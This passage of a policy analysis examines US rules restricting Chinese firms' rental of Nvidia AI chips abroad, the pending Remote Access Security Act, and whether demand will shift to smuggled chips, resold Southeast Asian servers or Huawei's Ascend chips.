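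The Remote Access Security Act would give the rule a firmer legal basis. The House passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but the Senate had not approved it by late November (Singh, *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*). The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Nvidia has warned customers that the bill would give the government broader power over cloud services and could expose providers and their customers to legal action. It might also let BIS restrict rental inside the United States.

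### Will demand move to smuggling or Chinese chips?

An obvious objection to the rule is that Chinese companies still want the computing power and will get it in ways that Washington can see and influence even less. Rented chips stay abroad, where a provider can switch them off, but smuggled chips can't be recovered.

This is more plausible than the large gap between a server's price and a month's rent suggests. A smuggled B300 bought for $350,000 costs about $10 an hour if used constantly for four years, not counting power and repairs. Renting one costs about $7 an hour. Tencent's bulk lease with Oracle cost the equivalent of about $4 an hour, but a company that has lost its lease may well pay $10.

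It is more doubtful that smugglers could supply enough chips. To replace all the computing power that Chinese companies rented in 2026, smugglers would have to move one to three times as much as they did in 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. The same rule now requires licences in the countries smugglers relied on most, and dealers in Shenzhen were already out of B300s. Smugglers could try other countries, such as India, through which C4ADS traced some shipments.

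The servers already in Southeast Asia are a bigger worry. A provider that loses its Chinese tenant may be left with thousands of B300s, debts to repay and falling rents. Each server is worth almost five times as much in China as elsewhere. Selling them to China would break US law, but DeepSeek's cluster was allegedly built from servers that were installed legally in a third country and then dismantled. BIS would have to watch for this in 2027, when most of the affected leases could end.

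Huawei will gain customers, but it cannot quickly make more chips while it is short of high-bandwidth memory, so for now the extra demand mostly means longer waits. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at foreign foundries.

The objection is stronger over several years. Developers that must train on Huawei's Ascend chips will fix the software problems that made DeepSeek's attempt fail, and their purchases will help Huawei pay for new factories. But Beijing was pushing companies towards domestic chips even when they could still rent Nvidia's, so the rule speeds up a shift that had already begun.

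Beijing could also offset much of the rule's effect by approving the roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. Chinese companies would then gain almost as much computing power as the 670,000 H100e that King thinks they rent abroad.
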